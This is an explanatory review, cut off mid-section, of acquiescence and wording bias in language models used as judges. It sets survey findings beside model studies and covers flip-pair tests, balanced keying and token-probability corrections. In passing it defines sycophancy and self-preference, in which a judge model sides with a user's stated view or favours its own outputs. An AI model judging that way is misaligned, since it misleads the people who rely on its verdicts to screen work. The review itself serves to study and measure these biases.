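# Acquiescence and wording bias when language models evaluate and criticise outputs

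## Response bias in surveys and in model judgments

Response bias is a systematic tendency to answer questions in ways that their content does not explain. Pollsters have worried about it since at least the 1940s, when an experiment showed that changing one verb in a question could move the result by sixteen percentage points or more. Language models raise the same problem because developers use them to evaluate text as well as to write it. A *judge* is a model that gives an output a verdict or a score. A *critic* is a model that describes the flaws in an output, often for a person deciding whether to trust it. *Self-evaluation* is a model's judgment of its own output.

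Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 24 and answers 398. A judge model receives this output with the question "Is this answer correct?" and replies yes. In a fresh conversation, it receives the same output with the question "Is this answer incorrect?" and again replies yes. The product is 408, so the first reply is wrong, but someone who asked only one of the questions would not see that the judge's replies contradict each other.

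The two questions differ in *polarity*, meaning whether they ask if a property is present or absent. A judge's *inconsistency rate* is the share of items on which it gives logically incompatible answers to a question and its negation, either yes to both or no to both. A judge that keeps answering yes shows *acquiescence*, the tendency to agree with a statement, or answer yes, regardless of the content. *Yes/no bias* is a wider term for a lean towards either answer that the content does not explain. It is needed because models do not reliably lean the way people do. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested for acquiescence in five models that classified legal texts and found that, in English, they leaned towards no.

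### Acquiescence in people

Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, a review of the field, put the average effect of acquiescence at about 10 per cent, based on several kinds of comparison. Across ten studies, 52 per cent of people agreed with an assertion, while 42 per cent disagreed with its opposite. Across seven studies, 22 per cent agreed with both a statement and its reversal, and 10 per cent disagreed with both. In eight more, the share who agreed with an assertion was 14 points higher than the share who picked the same view when choosing between two. Even when there is no question, people guess "agree" much more often than "disagree" if they have to guess which answer an experimenter has in mind.

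Psychologists have mostly explained acquiescence by personality, arguing that some people are agreeable in all their dealings, including when they answer questionnaires. Sociologists have pointed instead to deference, in which respondents endorse what a higher-status interviewer seems to assert. The evidence for both explanations is thin. People who acquiesce tend to be more sociable and cooperative, but none of these relationships is especially strong. Krosnick counted as many studies that failed to find more acquiescence among people of lower status as studies that found it.

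He favoured an explanation based on low effort, or *satisficing*, which means settling for an answer that will do. In the mild form, a person first looks for reasons to agree, as most people do when they test a claim, and tires before getting to the reasons against. In the stronger form, the person skips the evaluation and agrees because agreeing is polite. A good deal of evidence fits this account. Acquiescence rises when questions are hard, when respondents are tired or have been encouraged to guess, and among people with more limited cognitive skills. One finding against it is that people acquiesce no more on topics that matter less to them. Careless answering can also mislead researchers looking for acquiescence. *Survey quality and acquiescence bias* re-examined experiments that gave respondents opposite versions of yes/no questions about political beliefs, and traced one apparent relationship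 to inattentive and fraudulent respondents whom attention checks had not fully screened out.

How much of this carries over to models is unclear. Models don't get bored partway through a questionnaire, but they learned from text that people wrote, which is why Braun thought a human-like bias plausible. An early test found little support for that idea. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) put reworded opinion-poll questions to nine models of the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation, and no model followed the human pattern across all five response biases tested. Those models are long out of date, and the questions were about politics and society rather than the quality of outputs.

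### Sycophancy, leniency and self-preference

Three other tendencies can produce the same unwarranted yes. One is *sycophancy*, which is siding with a view that the user has expressed. If a judge agrees because the user wrote "I'm fairly sure 398 is right", it should lean towards no when the user says that 398 is wrong. Acquiescence can occur without any opinion in the prompt. The two are hard to separate in practice, since someone who asks "Isn't this correct?" hints at their own opinion.

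*Leniency is* a tendency to pass work that should fail. A lenient judge accepts the wrong answer 398 whether it is asked if the answer is correct or if it is incorrect, so its two judgments are consistent but both wrong. *Self-preference* is a tendency to rate one's own outputs above equally good outputs from elsewhere, so researchers test for it by changing who wrote the output while keeping the question to the judge the same.

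Some evidence suggests that sycophancy does not explain why models lean towards one end of a response scale. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave personality questionnaires to 56 models and found that some leaned towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end, regardless of the item. We would expect a general habit of pleasing people to push them all in the same direction. But these items were about the respondent's own character, and a model grading someone else's answer may behave differently.

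### The response model

Meyer and colleagues wrote down a simple equation for an answer on a rating scale:

*x* = *m* + *k*(*θ* − *m*) + *b* + *ε*

Here *x* is the answer and *m* the midpoint of the scale. The trait *θ* is what the item is meant to measure, which for a judge is its underlying assessment of the output. The key *k* is +1 for an ordinary item and −1 for a *reversed item*, which is worded so that agreement counts against the quality being measured. The bias *b* is positive for a lean towards agreement and negative for one towards disagreement, and *ε* is noise.

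Suppose two judges rate the statement "This answer is accurate" on a scale from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). Judge A has the highest possible opinion of the answer (*θ* = 5) and no bias, so it responds with 5. Judge B has a more moderate opinion (*θ* = 4) and a bias of +1, so it also responds with 5. The judges can't be told apart from these responses. Repeating the question a hundred times and averaging the responses would not help, because averaging reduces noise but not bias.

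Both judges then rate the reversed item, "This answer is inaccurate." Judge A gives it a 1. Judge B's opinion lowers its score by one point from the midpoint and its bias raises it by one, so it gives a 3. The assessment moves the responses to the two statements in opposite directions, while the bias moves both in the same direction. A researcher with both responses can therefore separate the two: half the sum, measured from the midpoint, gives the bias, and half the difference gives the assessment.

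*Balanced keying* uses equal numbers of ordinary and reversed items to cancel out a constant tendency to agree. Once the researcher has flipped the scores on the reversed items, this tendency raises scores on the ordinary items as much as it lowers scores on the reversed ones, so it doesn't affect the average.

The equation also helps in interpreting the survey figures. A lean towards agreement raises agreement with a statement and lowers disagreement with its opposite, so the gap between 52 and 42 per cent includes the lean twice, as a shift of about five points in each wording. The 14-point gap in the forced-choice comparison includes it once. "About 10 per cent" is therefore a rough yardstick, and anyone comparing a model with it should check which of the two quantities they are using.

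Balanced keying depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that *b* stays the same under both wordings, and the second is that the reversed item is the opposite of the ordinary one, so that a single *θ* serves for both. Balanced keying does not correct leniency, because leniency is part of *θ*. A judge that overrates bad answers will also overrate them when the question is reversed.

### Forbid and allow

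The best-known test of two opposed wordings shows that they can easily fail to be true opposites. In 1941 Donald Rugg published an experiment in which one group of Americans answered whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and another group whether it should forbid them. In this design, called a *split ballot*, randomly chosen halves of a sample receive different wordings of one question, so a large difference between their answers must come from the wording.

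*Investigating variation in replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) reports that 62 per cent answered "no" to allowing the speeches, but only 46 per cent answered "yes" to forbidding them. Frankovic's *Forbid Or Allow?* gives 75 and 54 per cent. These higher figures probably leave out the roughly one in six people who offered no opinion. In both sets of figures, a sizeable group of Americans would neither allow nor forbid the speeches.

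This result runs opposite to acquiescence, although writers often cite the two together. Rugg's respondents said no too often to both questions, whereas acquiescence would have led them to say yes too often. Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh (2013) call this a nay-saying bias in *Positive, negative, and bipolar questions*. In Frankovic's figures, 25 per cent said yes to allowing and 46 per cent said no to forbidding. This 21-point gap is about twice the gap between opposed statements in Krosnick's review, and in the opposite direction.

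The forbid/allow effect has replicated well. Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment in 36 samples with 6,344 participants and found a larger effect than the original. Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022) note in *Lack of replication or generalization?* that those samples covered ten countries and seven languages, though they were convenience samples, made up of whoever was easy to recruit. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser helped make the asymmetry a standard example with their 1981 book on question wording, which reported their own forbid/allow experiments from the 1970s. But the effect does not appear on every topic. In a 1989 American survey that Frankovic describes, 34 per cent would forbid a speech by an admitted communist and 35 per cent would not allow it.

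Other wording effects are less consistent across countries. In 1974 Schuman and Presser asked some respondents whether a person should be "allowed to speak" against religion, and others whether a person should be "allowed the freedom to speak" against it. Support was 65.8 per cent with the first wording and 71.7 per cent with the second. Silber and colleagues repeated the experiment in eleven countries and found the effect in five.

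Researchers have offered several explanations for why people refuse both to forbid and to allow something. Rugg, quoted in Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*, thought that the word "forbid" "makes the implied threat to civil liberties more apparent". Hippler and Schwarz, in *Not forbidding isn't allowing* (1986), attributed the pattern to indifferent respondents, who in four experiments with 1,008 German adults endorsed neither forbidding nor allowing, and so answered no to both. Holleman, in *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* (2006), traced the difference to the last step of answering, where people with similar attitudes translate them differently into the available answers. In each account, the extra noes come from what the words mean to people rather than from a preference for answering "no".

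This matters for model judges because "correct" and "incorrect" are exact opposites for an answer to 17 × 24, but not always for an essay. If an essay contains one doubtful claim, a judge might reasonably reject both labels, and the equation would count the two noes as a negative bias. The risk is greater when the criteria are less clear-cut. Kamoen and colleagues ran twelve split-ballot studies in which people read a text and then rated it, which is about as close as survey research comes to the work of a model judge. For five of thirteen word pairs, readers disagreed with the negative wording more than they agreed with the positive one. For example, they rated a text as more personal when asked how *impersonal* it was than when asked how personal it was, by 0.59 points on a scale of about seven. The other eight pairs showed no effect that held across the studies.

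In a split-ballot experiment, each person answers only one wording, because someone who saw both would notice and might make their answers consistent. The experiment therefore yields group percentages but can't show which individuals would contradict themselves. A model that starts each conversation afresh can judge the same output under both wordings with no memory of its earlier reply, so researchers can count contradictions item by item.

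### Error rates of a judge

Evaluating outputs has an advantage over polling because there is often a right answer to compare the judgment with. The *true positive rate* is the share of correct outputs that a judge accepts, and the *true negative rate* is the share of incorrect outputs that it rejects. A *false acceptance* occurs when the judge accepts an incorrect output, and the false acceptance rate is one minus the true negative rate.

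The invented counts below describe a judge that, without bias, would accept 80 of 100 correct outputs and reject 70 of 100 incorrect ones. The judge has a bias of ten points towards answering yes. Answering yes to "Is this answer incorrect?" means rejecting the output.

| Question | Correct outputs accepted | Correct outputs rejected | Incorrect outputs accepted | Incorrect outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
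| "Is this answer correct?" | 90 | 10 | 40 | 60 |
| "Is this answer incorrect?" | 70 | 30 | 20 | 80 |

The true positive rate falls from 90 to 70 per cent when the question changes, and the true negative rate rises from 60 to 80. Overall accuracy is 75 per cent in both rows, so reporting only accuracy would hide the effect. Across the two questions, the judge answers yes 240 times about 200 outputs, so its answers must be inconsistent for at least 40 of them, or 20 per cent. Similarly, Krosnick reports that people answer factual yes/no questions correctly more often when the right answer is yes.

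A lenient judge could also produce the first row, but its second row would then look the same, with 40 incorrect outputs accepted under either wording. A judge could also be biased towards both the word yes and the favourable verdict. *Verdict attachment* is a pull towards the affirmative verdict that remains when answer word, label and position are balanced, and two wordings with the same pair of answers cannot isolate it. The choice of wording still matters a good deal to someone who uses the judge in the table to keep wrong answers out of a product, because the judge accepts twice as many of them when asked "Is this answer correct?" as it does with the other wording.

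## Whether models lean towards yes or towards no

Some models lean towards yes, like the judge in the invented example, and others lean towards no. The same model can also switch direction when the topic or the wording changes. Most of the evidence comes from asking models about contracts, general knowledge and personal choices, rather than asking them to judge model outputs. *When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar split among 14 models used as judges, with some model families tending to agree and others to reject.

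### Braun's five wordings

Tjuatja and colleagues ran the first direct test of acquiescence in language models. They rewrote 176 opinion-poll questions to begin with a phrase like "Wouldn't you agree that", with yes and no as the options. One of the original questions was whether the United States was more united or more divided than before the coronavirus outbreak. Each of nine models answered each version 50 times. An acquiescent model should have chosen the first option more often after the rewrite, but the models showed no consistent pattern. Braun pointed out that the rewritten questions were also ambiguous, since "no" can express agreement with a question that begins "Wouldn't you".

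Braun's own study, from September 2025, used about 7,600 questions and simpler wordings. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Small 24B, Gemma 2 27B and GPT-4o, which date from 2024 and early 2025. Seven of the nine tasks were in English. They included sorting contract clauses by type, recognising hearsay evidence and deciding whether a sentence defines a term. The German and Polish tasks asked whether clauses in consumer contracts were void or unfair. Each question came in five wordings:

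- Neutral: "What kind of clause is this?", to be answered "Valid" or "Void"
- Yes/no: "Is this clause valid?"
- Agreement: "Do you agree that this clause is valid?"
- Negated agreement: "Don't you agree that this clause is valid?"
- Disagreement: "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

In English, Braun found the opposite of acquiescence. When the neutral question was reworded as a plain yes/no question, so that choosing the first option meant saying yes, answers equivalent to "no" rose in all five models, by 31 per cent in Llama 3.3 70B and by up to 203 per cent in Mistral Small. With "Do you agree", they rose by 29 to 187 per cent. With "Do you disagree", "no" means the opposite, but "no" answers still rose in four models, by 6 to 292 per cent, and fell by 83 per cent in Llama 3.3 70B. Braun concluded that the models were biased towards the word "no", regardless of its meaning.

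The other two languages, German and Polish, showed no clear pattern. In German, three models answered "no" more often with the plain yes/no question and two did so less often. In Polish, four answered "no" more often and one less often. Each language had only one task, so the difference from English may come from the task rather than the language.

### The bias in the neutral question

These increases are all measured against answers to the neutral question, which were themselves strongly biased. The first option was correct for just under half of the English questions (1,679 of 3,394). The percentages below, calculated from Braun's counts, show how often the models chose it.

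| Model | Neutral question | "Is it ...?" | "Do you agree ...?" | "Don't you agree ...?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86 | 59 | 67 | 75 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80 | 38 | 42 | 49 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88 | 71 | 75 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52 | 37 | 38 | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 63 | 37 | 42 | 47 |

An unbiased model would score about 49 in every column. With the neutral question, all five models chose the first option too often, four of them by a wide margin, so much of the rise in "no" answers corrected an earlier error. When the question changed to yes/no, overall English accuracy rose in four models, for example from 58 to 80 per cent in Mistral Small, and fell from 84 to 82 per cent in Llama 3.3 70B.

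In one small task, models judged whether a clause restricts a party from soliciting the other party's customers. The neutral and yes/no versions used the same question, but the permitted answers were "Restricted" or "Unrestricted" in the neutral version and "Yes" or "No" in the other. In the neutral version, every model answered "Restricted" for all 84 clauses, and half of those answers were wrong. In the yes/no version, accuracy was between 94 and 98 per cent. The share of negative answers rose from zero to about half because the models answered more accurately, not because they were biased towards "no".

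Judged against the correct answers instead, two models said yes too often to the plain yes/no question, and three (Mistral Small, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o) said yes too rarely. The three models' lean towards no came almost entirely from one task, which asked whether a clause capped a party's liability. About half of the task's 1,246 clauses did, but each of the three said yes to fewer than 240. On the other six English tasks combined, each of them gave within about 2 per cent of the correct number of yeses. The liability task also counted time limits on bringing claims as caps, so a model that overlooked this part of the definition would have said no because of what the clause contained, not because of a general tendency to say no.

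The result for "Do you disagree" is harder to interpret. Braun compared the noes with second-option answers to the neutral question, but a "no" here stands for the first option. The published tables also conflict. The summary lists 2,004 of Llama 3.1 8B's English answers as "yes", but the detailed results count the same 2,004 as choices of the first option, which should be noes. The other models' figures conflict in the same way. If the summary is labelled correctly, all five models said yes too often when asked if they disagreed, which contradicts Braun's conclusion. If the detailed results are correct, all five said no too often, and some answered as if the word "disagree" were missing. GPT-4o would then have scored 5 per cent on the customer-soliciting clauses, against 95 per cent with the plain question. Braun published the individual responses, so a recount could show which table is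 correct.

Braun tested only one prompt per wording and acknowledged that other prompts might give other results. *BiAxisBias* (2026) measured the effect of rephrasing by asking models whether they agreed with various statements, using five equivalent questions. The answer changed at least once for 17.1 per cent of the 1,600 combinations of model and statement. Any two wordings produced different answers 7.0 per cent of the time, compared with 4.2 per cent when an identical question was repeated. Rephrasing therefore added about three percentage points of disagreement, too little to account for Braun's largest shifts. But answers to legal questions may be more sensitive to wording. In *Prompting from the bench* (2025), every model gave inconsistent answers across nine wordings of questions about what legal language covers, even when the only change was to reverse the options or add a negation.

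Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, further objects that Braun asked questions in only one direction. Without the matching question "Is this clause void?", a preference for a word cannot be distinguished from a preference for a verdict. The "no" option also always came last, a confound that Huang (2026) examined in moral judgments in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*.

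The three yes/no wordings in the table avoid the baseline problem because they share the same answers in the same order. As acquiescence predicts, all five models answered yes more often to "Do you agree" than to the plain question, and more often still to "Don't you agree". The total rise in Braun's data was between 5 and 16 points, which is much smaller than the change caused by replacing the answer labels.

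### A lean that changes sign

Bhatt and Ivanova (2025), in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, avoided a neutral baseline altogether. They used sets of questions with equal numbers of correct yeses and noes, and defined bias as

bias = (number of yeses − number of noes) / number of questions

A model's lean can be scored as its share of yes answers minus its share of no answers. A model that always answers yes scores +1, one that always answers no scores −1, and one that gives equal numbers of each scores 0. A model that answers yes to 60 of 100 questions scores +0.2. The score measures bias only on balanced sets, where yes is the right answer to half the questions. If 80 of 100 outputs are correct, a perfect judge asked "Is this correct?" about each one would score +0.6.

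The researchers tested 16 open models from four families, Falcon, Qwen, MPT and OLMo. One set of 2,100 questions tested general knowledge, such as whether an iguana basks in the sun. The other set, of 2,056 questions, described a situation first, asking for example whether Chao is helping Yan if Chao is making Yan's job easier. The models saw the question either alone or with a one-line instruction and two worked examples, one answered yes and the other no. The researchers compared the probabilities that the model gave to "yes" and "no" as the next word, rather than reading a written reply.

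Models from the same family leaned the same way under the same conditions, but the direction changed between conditions. Without worked examples, all four families leaned towards yes on general knowledge, and three of them leaned towards no on the situations. Adding worked examples reversed MPT's slight lean towards yes on general knowledge and Falcon's lean on the situations. The examples reduced the size of the bias in every family except MPT.

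Instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, also reduced bias. Bhatt and Ivanova compared each tuned model with its untuned counterpart and found that bias fell by an average of 0.15 to 0.17 in three of the four conditions, equivalent to moving about eight in every hundred answers from one answer option to the other. In the fourth condition, bare questions about situations, it fell by only 0.04.

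These models are small and now old, but recent ones vary just as much, at least on questions of taste. Parikh asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, such as whether to call a cat Luna or Willow, and put the question separately for each option. A model that simply preferred one name would answer yes half the time. On average, the models answered yes 48 per cent of the time to "Is Luna the better choice?", 31 per cent when the question first listed both names, and 71 per cent to "Should I go with Luna?". With the first wording, the rate was 91 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 61 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8. Not all of this is bias, because a model can reasonably refuse to rank two names, which a forced yes/no format records as two noes, or find either name acceptable and answer yes to both.

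### Correcting the lean with token probabilities

If a model puts too much probability on one answer word, the obvious remedy is to subtract the excess. Bhatt and Ivanova tried two ways of estimating it. For their "Generic" correction, they measured how probable "yes" and "no" are when the model has seen no question, then subtracted the logarithms of these probabilities from the scores for each real question. This assumes that the model has the same built-in preference whatever the question.

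Their "Specific" correction estimates the excess from the questions themselves. It takes 80 per cent of a dataset and calculates

*c* = ½ (average log-probability of yes − average log-probability of no)

It then shifts the two scores for each remaining question by *c* in opposite directions, so that their averages match. For example, if "yes" scores 0.8 higher than "no" on average, *c* is 0.4, and the corrected answer is yes only if the original "yes" score leads by more than 0.8 on that question. The split is rotated so that every question receives a correction estimated from other questions.

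The table gives the average percentage changes relative to the uncorrected models. A change in bias of −100 means the bias disappeared, and a change below −100 means it reversed.

| Questions and prompt | Generic: bias | Generic: accuracy | Specific: bias | Specific: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, bare question | −151 | −13 | −102 | +1 |
| Situations, bare question | −136 | −6 | −91 | +2 |
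| General knowledge, with examples | −56 | +2 | −93 | +7 |
| Situations, with examples | −208 | −1 | −106 | +5 |

The Specific correction removed nearly all the bias and made the models slightly more accurate. The Generic correction overcorrected in three of the four conditions, and for situations with examples it left a bias about as large as the original but in the opposite direction. A preference measured without a question poorly predicted how the model would answer real questions.

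The better method would be risky for a judge, because it assumes that yes and no should be about equally likely. If 90 per cent of the outputs are correct, bringing the averages for yes and no closer together would push the judge towards rejecting good work. The user would need a calibration set with a known balance of correct and incorrect outputs, and access to the model's token probabilities.

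### Questions that invite agreement

A model without a general lean towards yes may still say yes more often when a question is worded to encourage agreement. Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, altered yes/no questions by substituting a synonym or an antonym, or by adding a phrase seeking agreement or a stronger version of one. Many of the open and commercial models became more likely to say yes after an agreement-seeking phrase. Antonyms, which should reverse the answer, were especially damaging to consistency.

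*Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) varied whether a yes/no question proposed the right answer or a wrong one. In one example, a person asks how to file a small claim against a national chain, and the correct category is "courts". The prompt might be "Is this a courts question?", which names the right category, or "Is this a consumer question?", which names a wrong one. Each also had a negated form, such as "This is not a courts question, correct?". The benchmark contains 37,294 such questions about law, finance and medicine, and the researchers put them to nine open models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters.

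Average accuracy on the yes/no questions was between 52 and 61 per cent, where guessing would give about 50. Most models did better when the right answer was yes. Mistral 7B got all the "yes" questions right in 31 per cent of cases, but did not get all the "no" questions right in any case. The two Phi models instead got all the "no" questions right in slightly more cases than all the "yes" questions. No model answered all the yes/no questions correctly for any case.

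This looks like a lean towards yes, the opposite of Braun's conclusion, but the wording may have produced much of it. Two of the three basic phrasings in *Framing QA* end in "correct?" or "right?", agreement-seeking phrases like those Takayama and colleagues tested. The negated questions are also ambiguous. Someone who answers "No" to "This is not a consumer question, correct?" may mean "No, it isn't", which is true, but the scoring would count it as an error.

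When Kim and colleagues turned the yes/no questions into multiple choice, the models also tended to choose whichever option the question named. Neutral questions gave accuracies of 55 to 62 per cent. Questions that favoured the correct option raised accuracy to between 70 and 90 per cent, and questions that favoured a wrong one lowered it in seven of the nine models. A preference for the word "yes" cannot explain this, because the answers were letters. Naming a verdict in the question put to a judge could therefore affect the result even if the answer format avoids "yes" and "no".

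Parikh found that adding "right?" to a suggestion, as in "Luna is the better choice, right?", made older models agree more than the plain question did, but made the newest releases in five of six model families agree less. Parikh then replaced "yes" and "no" with letters whose meanings alternated. The older models' extra agreement mostly disappeared, falling from 24 points to 6 in Phi-4 and from 16 to 0 in Qwen 2.5 72B, so a habit of saying "yes" had probably caused much of it. The newer models still agreed less when the suggestion ended in "right?", but they agreed more readily when it ended in "maybe?".

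### Possible causes

Word frequency is the simplest explanation. If "yes" follows questions more often than "no" in the training text, a model might produce it by default. Bhatt and Ivanova were interested in this because psychologists have suggested that children say yes too often for the same reason. A fixed preference should favour the same answer on every dataset, and the Generic correction should remove it, but neither happened. Their test doesn't rule out a subtler effect of frequency, though. How common "yes" is with no question before it is a poor guide to how common it is after questions about contracts, or questions ending in "right?", and a model could learn a different default for each.

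Social pressure is the usual explanation for why people lean towards yes. Bhatt and Ivanova argued that human yes-saying depends on wanting to conform or make a good impression, and that models do not share it because they learn only from patterns in language. This explains the absence of a general lean towards yes better than it explains the effect of agreement-seeking phrases. People usually agree with a speaker who asks for confirmation, and models learn from text that includes such replies, so a model could pick up the pattern without any wish to please. Consistent with this, Takayama and colleagues found some of the tendencies in models that had only been through pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text.

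The later stages of training seem to have mixed effects. They reduced the general lean in Bhatt and Ivanova's models. Tjuatja and colleagues found that versions of Llama 2 tuned with human feedback reacted less to biased wording than the untuned versions, though more to typing errors. But tuning can make a model more responsive to the user's tone. Parikh examined four open models at successive stages of training. Before tuning, none agreed noticeably more with "maybe?" than with "right?". Afterwards all four did, by 10 to 28 points, and they had also become more likely to endorse a choice the user claimed to have settled on.

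None of the four developed the resistance to "right?" found in recent commercial models. Companies may have added a training step that the open models lack, perhaps to reduce sycophancy, but Parikh could not identify one. The newer models are also more capable, so their resistance may not come from a deliberate attempt to stop them agreeing.

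## Separating the word, its position and the verdict in a yes/no answer

When a prompt ends "Answer yes or no", the reply "yes" is an affirmative verdict, a particular word and the first option listed. A judge that accepts 398 as the product of 17 and 24 may have got the arithmetic wrong, or it may favour the word "yes", the first option, or the affirmative verdict however it is expressed. Asking the reversed question helps to separate the judgment from these biases, but it doesn't separate the biases from one another. Braun's models, for example, may have leaned towards "no" partly because it was always the last option.

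Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, designed a set of questions to measure each influence separately. The November 2026 version covers 20 moral dilemmas, on subjects such as assisted suicide and the killing of a tyrant. Each dilemma sets an action favoured by weighing costs and benefits against one that follows a moral rule. Between June and August 2026, Huang put the questions to ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. Most models ran at several reasoning settings, for a total of 23 configurations. Huang collected 1.35 million replies, each in a fresh conversation. The models were giving their own moral views, not judging outputs.

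### Measuring stance on a scale

Huang first estimated each model's view without using a yes/no question. The models rated how acceptable each course of action was, for example from 0 to 10. The stance, *θ*, is the difference between the two ratings as a fraction of the scale. A model that gives the cost-benefit action 8 and the alternative 3 has a stance of +0.5. Huang averaged over 24 versions of the rating question, which differed in the length and direction of the scale, the wording and the course of action being rated.

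Ratings depend on wording too. The stance varied between versions by about 0.10 to 0.21, on an axis from −1 to +1. In the median configuration, random variation between repeats accounted for only about 10 per cent of this variance, so asking the same question more often would barely have reduced it. But the dilemmas differed much more, spanning at least 1.35 points of the axis in every configuration, so the scale could still distinguish them.

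### The flip pair

The models then answered two yes/no questions that differed in one word: "Do you approve" of the action, and "Do you oppose" it. Let *p*₊ be the share of replies in favour of the action when the question is about approval, where "yes" favours it. Let *p*₋ be the share in favour when the question is about opposition, where "no" favours it. Then

*z* = *p*₊ + *p*₋ − 1

*b* = *p*₊ − *p*₋

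Suppose a model answers yes to 70 of 100 approval questions and no to 90 of 100 opposition questions. Its stance is *z* = 0.7 + 0.9 − 1 = +0.6, and its bias is *b* = 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2. A model that always answers no has a stance of 0 and a bias of −1.

The bias equals the share of yes answers minus the share of no answers, as in Bhatt and Ivanova's measure. A flip pair needs no answer key, because a consistent model answers yes to exactly one of the two questions, whatever its verdict on the action.

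### The effect of printed order

Huang next asked every pair with the instruction to answer "yes or no" and again with "no or yes". A preference for a word stays the same when the order changes, while a preference for a position switches to the other word:

*b* ("yes" first) = word + position

*b* ("no" first) = word − position

The word effect is half the sum of the two biases, and the position effect is half their difference. A negative word effect means a lean towards "no", and a negative position effect means a lean towards the option listed second.

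Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning switched off, had a bias of −0.91 when "yes" came first. It said yes in fewer than 5 per cent of its replies, where a consistent model would have said yes in half. The bias splits as

−0.91 = −0.70 (word) − 0.21 (position)

Sonnet 4.5 favoured both the word "no" and the second option. These biases reinforced each other when the instruction listed "yes" first and partly cancelled when it listed "no" first. Huang's unrounded figures imply a bias of −0.696 + 0.212 = −0.48 with "no" first, or about 26 per cent yes answers. Listing "no" first instead of "yes" therefore made yes answers about five times as common.

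The exact size of the position effect is uncertain because many of Sonnet 4.5's replies could not be read as a yes or a no. About 3 per cent were unreadable when "yes" came first and about 35 per cent when "no" came first. Huang used only complete sets of four matching replies, which left 736 of the 1,728 planned.

### Neutral labels and verdict attachment

The "word" effect could still mean either that Sonnet 4.5 favoured the word "no" or that it favoured rejecting whatever the question proposed. To tell these apart, Huang had the models answer with letters, for example "A" for yes and "B" for no.

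The letters used to label answers also introduce bias. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral choices were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". Huang therefore used all eight combinations of question (approve or oppose), letter (A or B for yes) and order (yes or no first). Picking A gives the affirmative answer in half the combinations and the negative answer in the other half, so a preference for A cancels out. A preference for the first option and the model's actual stance cancel out in the same way. Verdict attachment is the remaining difference, calculated as the share of affirmative answers minus the share of negative ones.

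The table shows some of the results with reasoning switched off. The first three columns of figures come from yes/no answers, and the last comes from letter answers.

| Model | Bias, "yes" first | Word | Position | Verdict attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.27 | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.01 |
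| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.26 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.01 | +0.03 | −0.02 | +0.10 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

Sonnet 4.5's lean towards no almost vanished when it answered with letters, which also counts against the idea that it had no firm view. A model that neither approves nor opposes, like some of Rugg's respondents, would answer no to both questions whether it used words or letters. The letter result covers only 11 dilemmas because some replies were missing. With the numbers 1 and 2 as labels, Huang had data for all 18 dilemmas in the main analysis, and the lean was −0.13, still far smaller than −0.70.

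GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model, shows the opposite pattern. Its ordinary flip test gave −0.08, so it would look nearly unbiased on that test alone. When it answered with letters, about 71 per cent of its answers were affirmative, which means it often affirmed both that it approved of an action and that it opposed the same action. A lack of firm views can't explain this, because it would lead the model to answer no to both. The lean towards affirmative answers also appeared with four other pairs of labels, ranging from +0.20 to +0.39. Sonnet 5's lean was less stable, falling from +0.26 with letters to −0.10 with plus and minus signs.

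It is not clear why Luna's bias toward the affirmative verdict disappears when it answers with "yes" and "no". If the effects add up, Luna must have a bias against the word "yes" about as strong as its bias toward the affirmative verdict. But it was biased toward "I do" when the labels were "I do" and "I do not", and it had almost no bias between the Chinese words for yes and no. Luna may instead answer in a different way when the labels are letters. The letter prompts also still use the word "yes" to explain what each letter means, so Huang removed the word only from the answer.

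Luna's result also depends on how the question is reversed. Huang replaced the approve/oppose pair with questions about opposite actions, such as "Should the doctor give the drug?" and "Should the doctor withhold the drug?" Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.13, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. Its ordinary flip test moved from −0.08 to −0.35, so a test that had shown little bias now showed a clear lean towards no. Sonnet 4.5's word effect grew from −0.70 to −0.85. The +0.42 therefore describes Luna's response to one pair of verbs, not a fixed property of the model.

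### When firm views hide a bias

A model may also appear unbiased because the questions are too easy to reveal a bias. If it is certain that an action is wrong, a slight preference for "yes" won't change its answer. Huang modelled this with

*p*₊ = *σ*((*θ* + *m*) / *s*)

*p*₋ = *σ*((*θ* − *m*) / *s*)

The logistic function *σ* turns any number into a probability, mapping zero to 0.5 and large positive numbers to nearly 1. The stance *θ* comes from the rating scale. The susceptibility *m* is how far the wording pushes the model, measured in the same units as the stance. The last parameter, *s*, describes how decisive the model is. When *s* is small, even a slight preference produces nearly unanimous answers.

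Suppose *m* is −0.2 and *s* is 0.2. On a dilemma where the model is evenly split (*θ* = 0), *p*₊ is 0.27 and *p*₋ is 0.73, so the bias is −0.46. On one where the model strongly favours the action (*θ* = 0.8), the same push gives shares of 0.95 and 0.99, so the bias is only −0.04.

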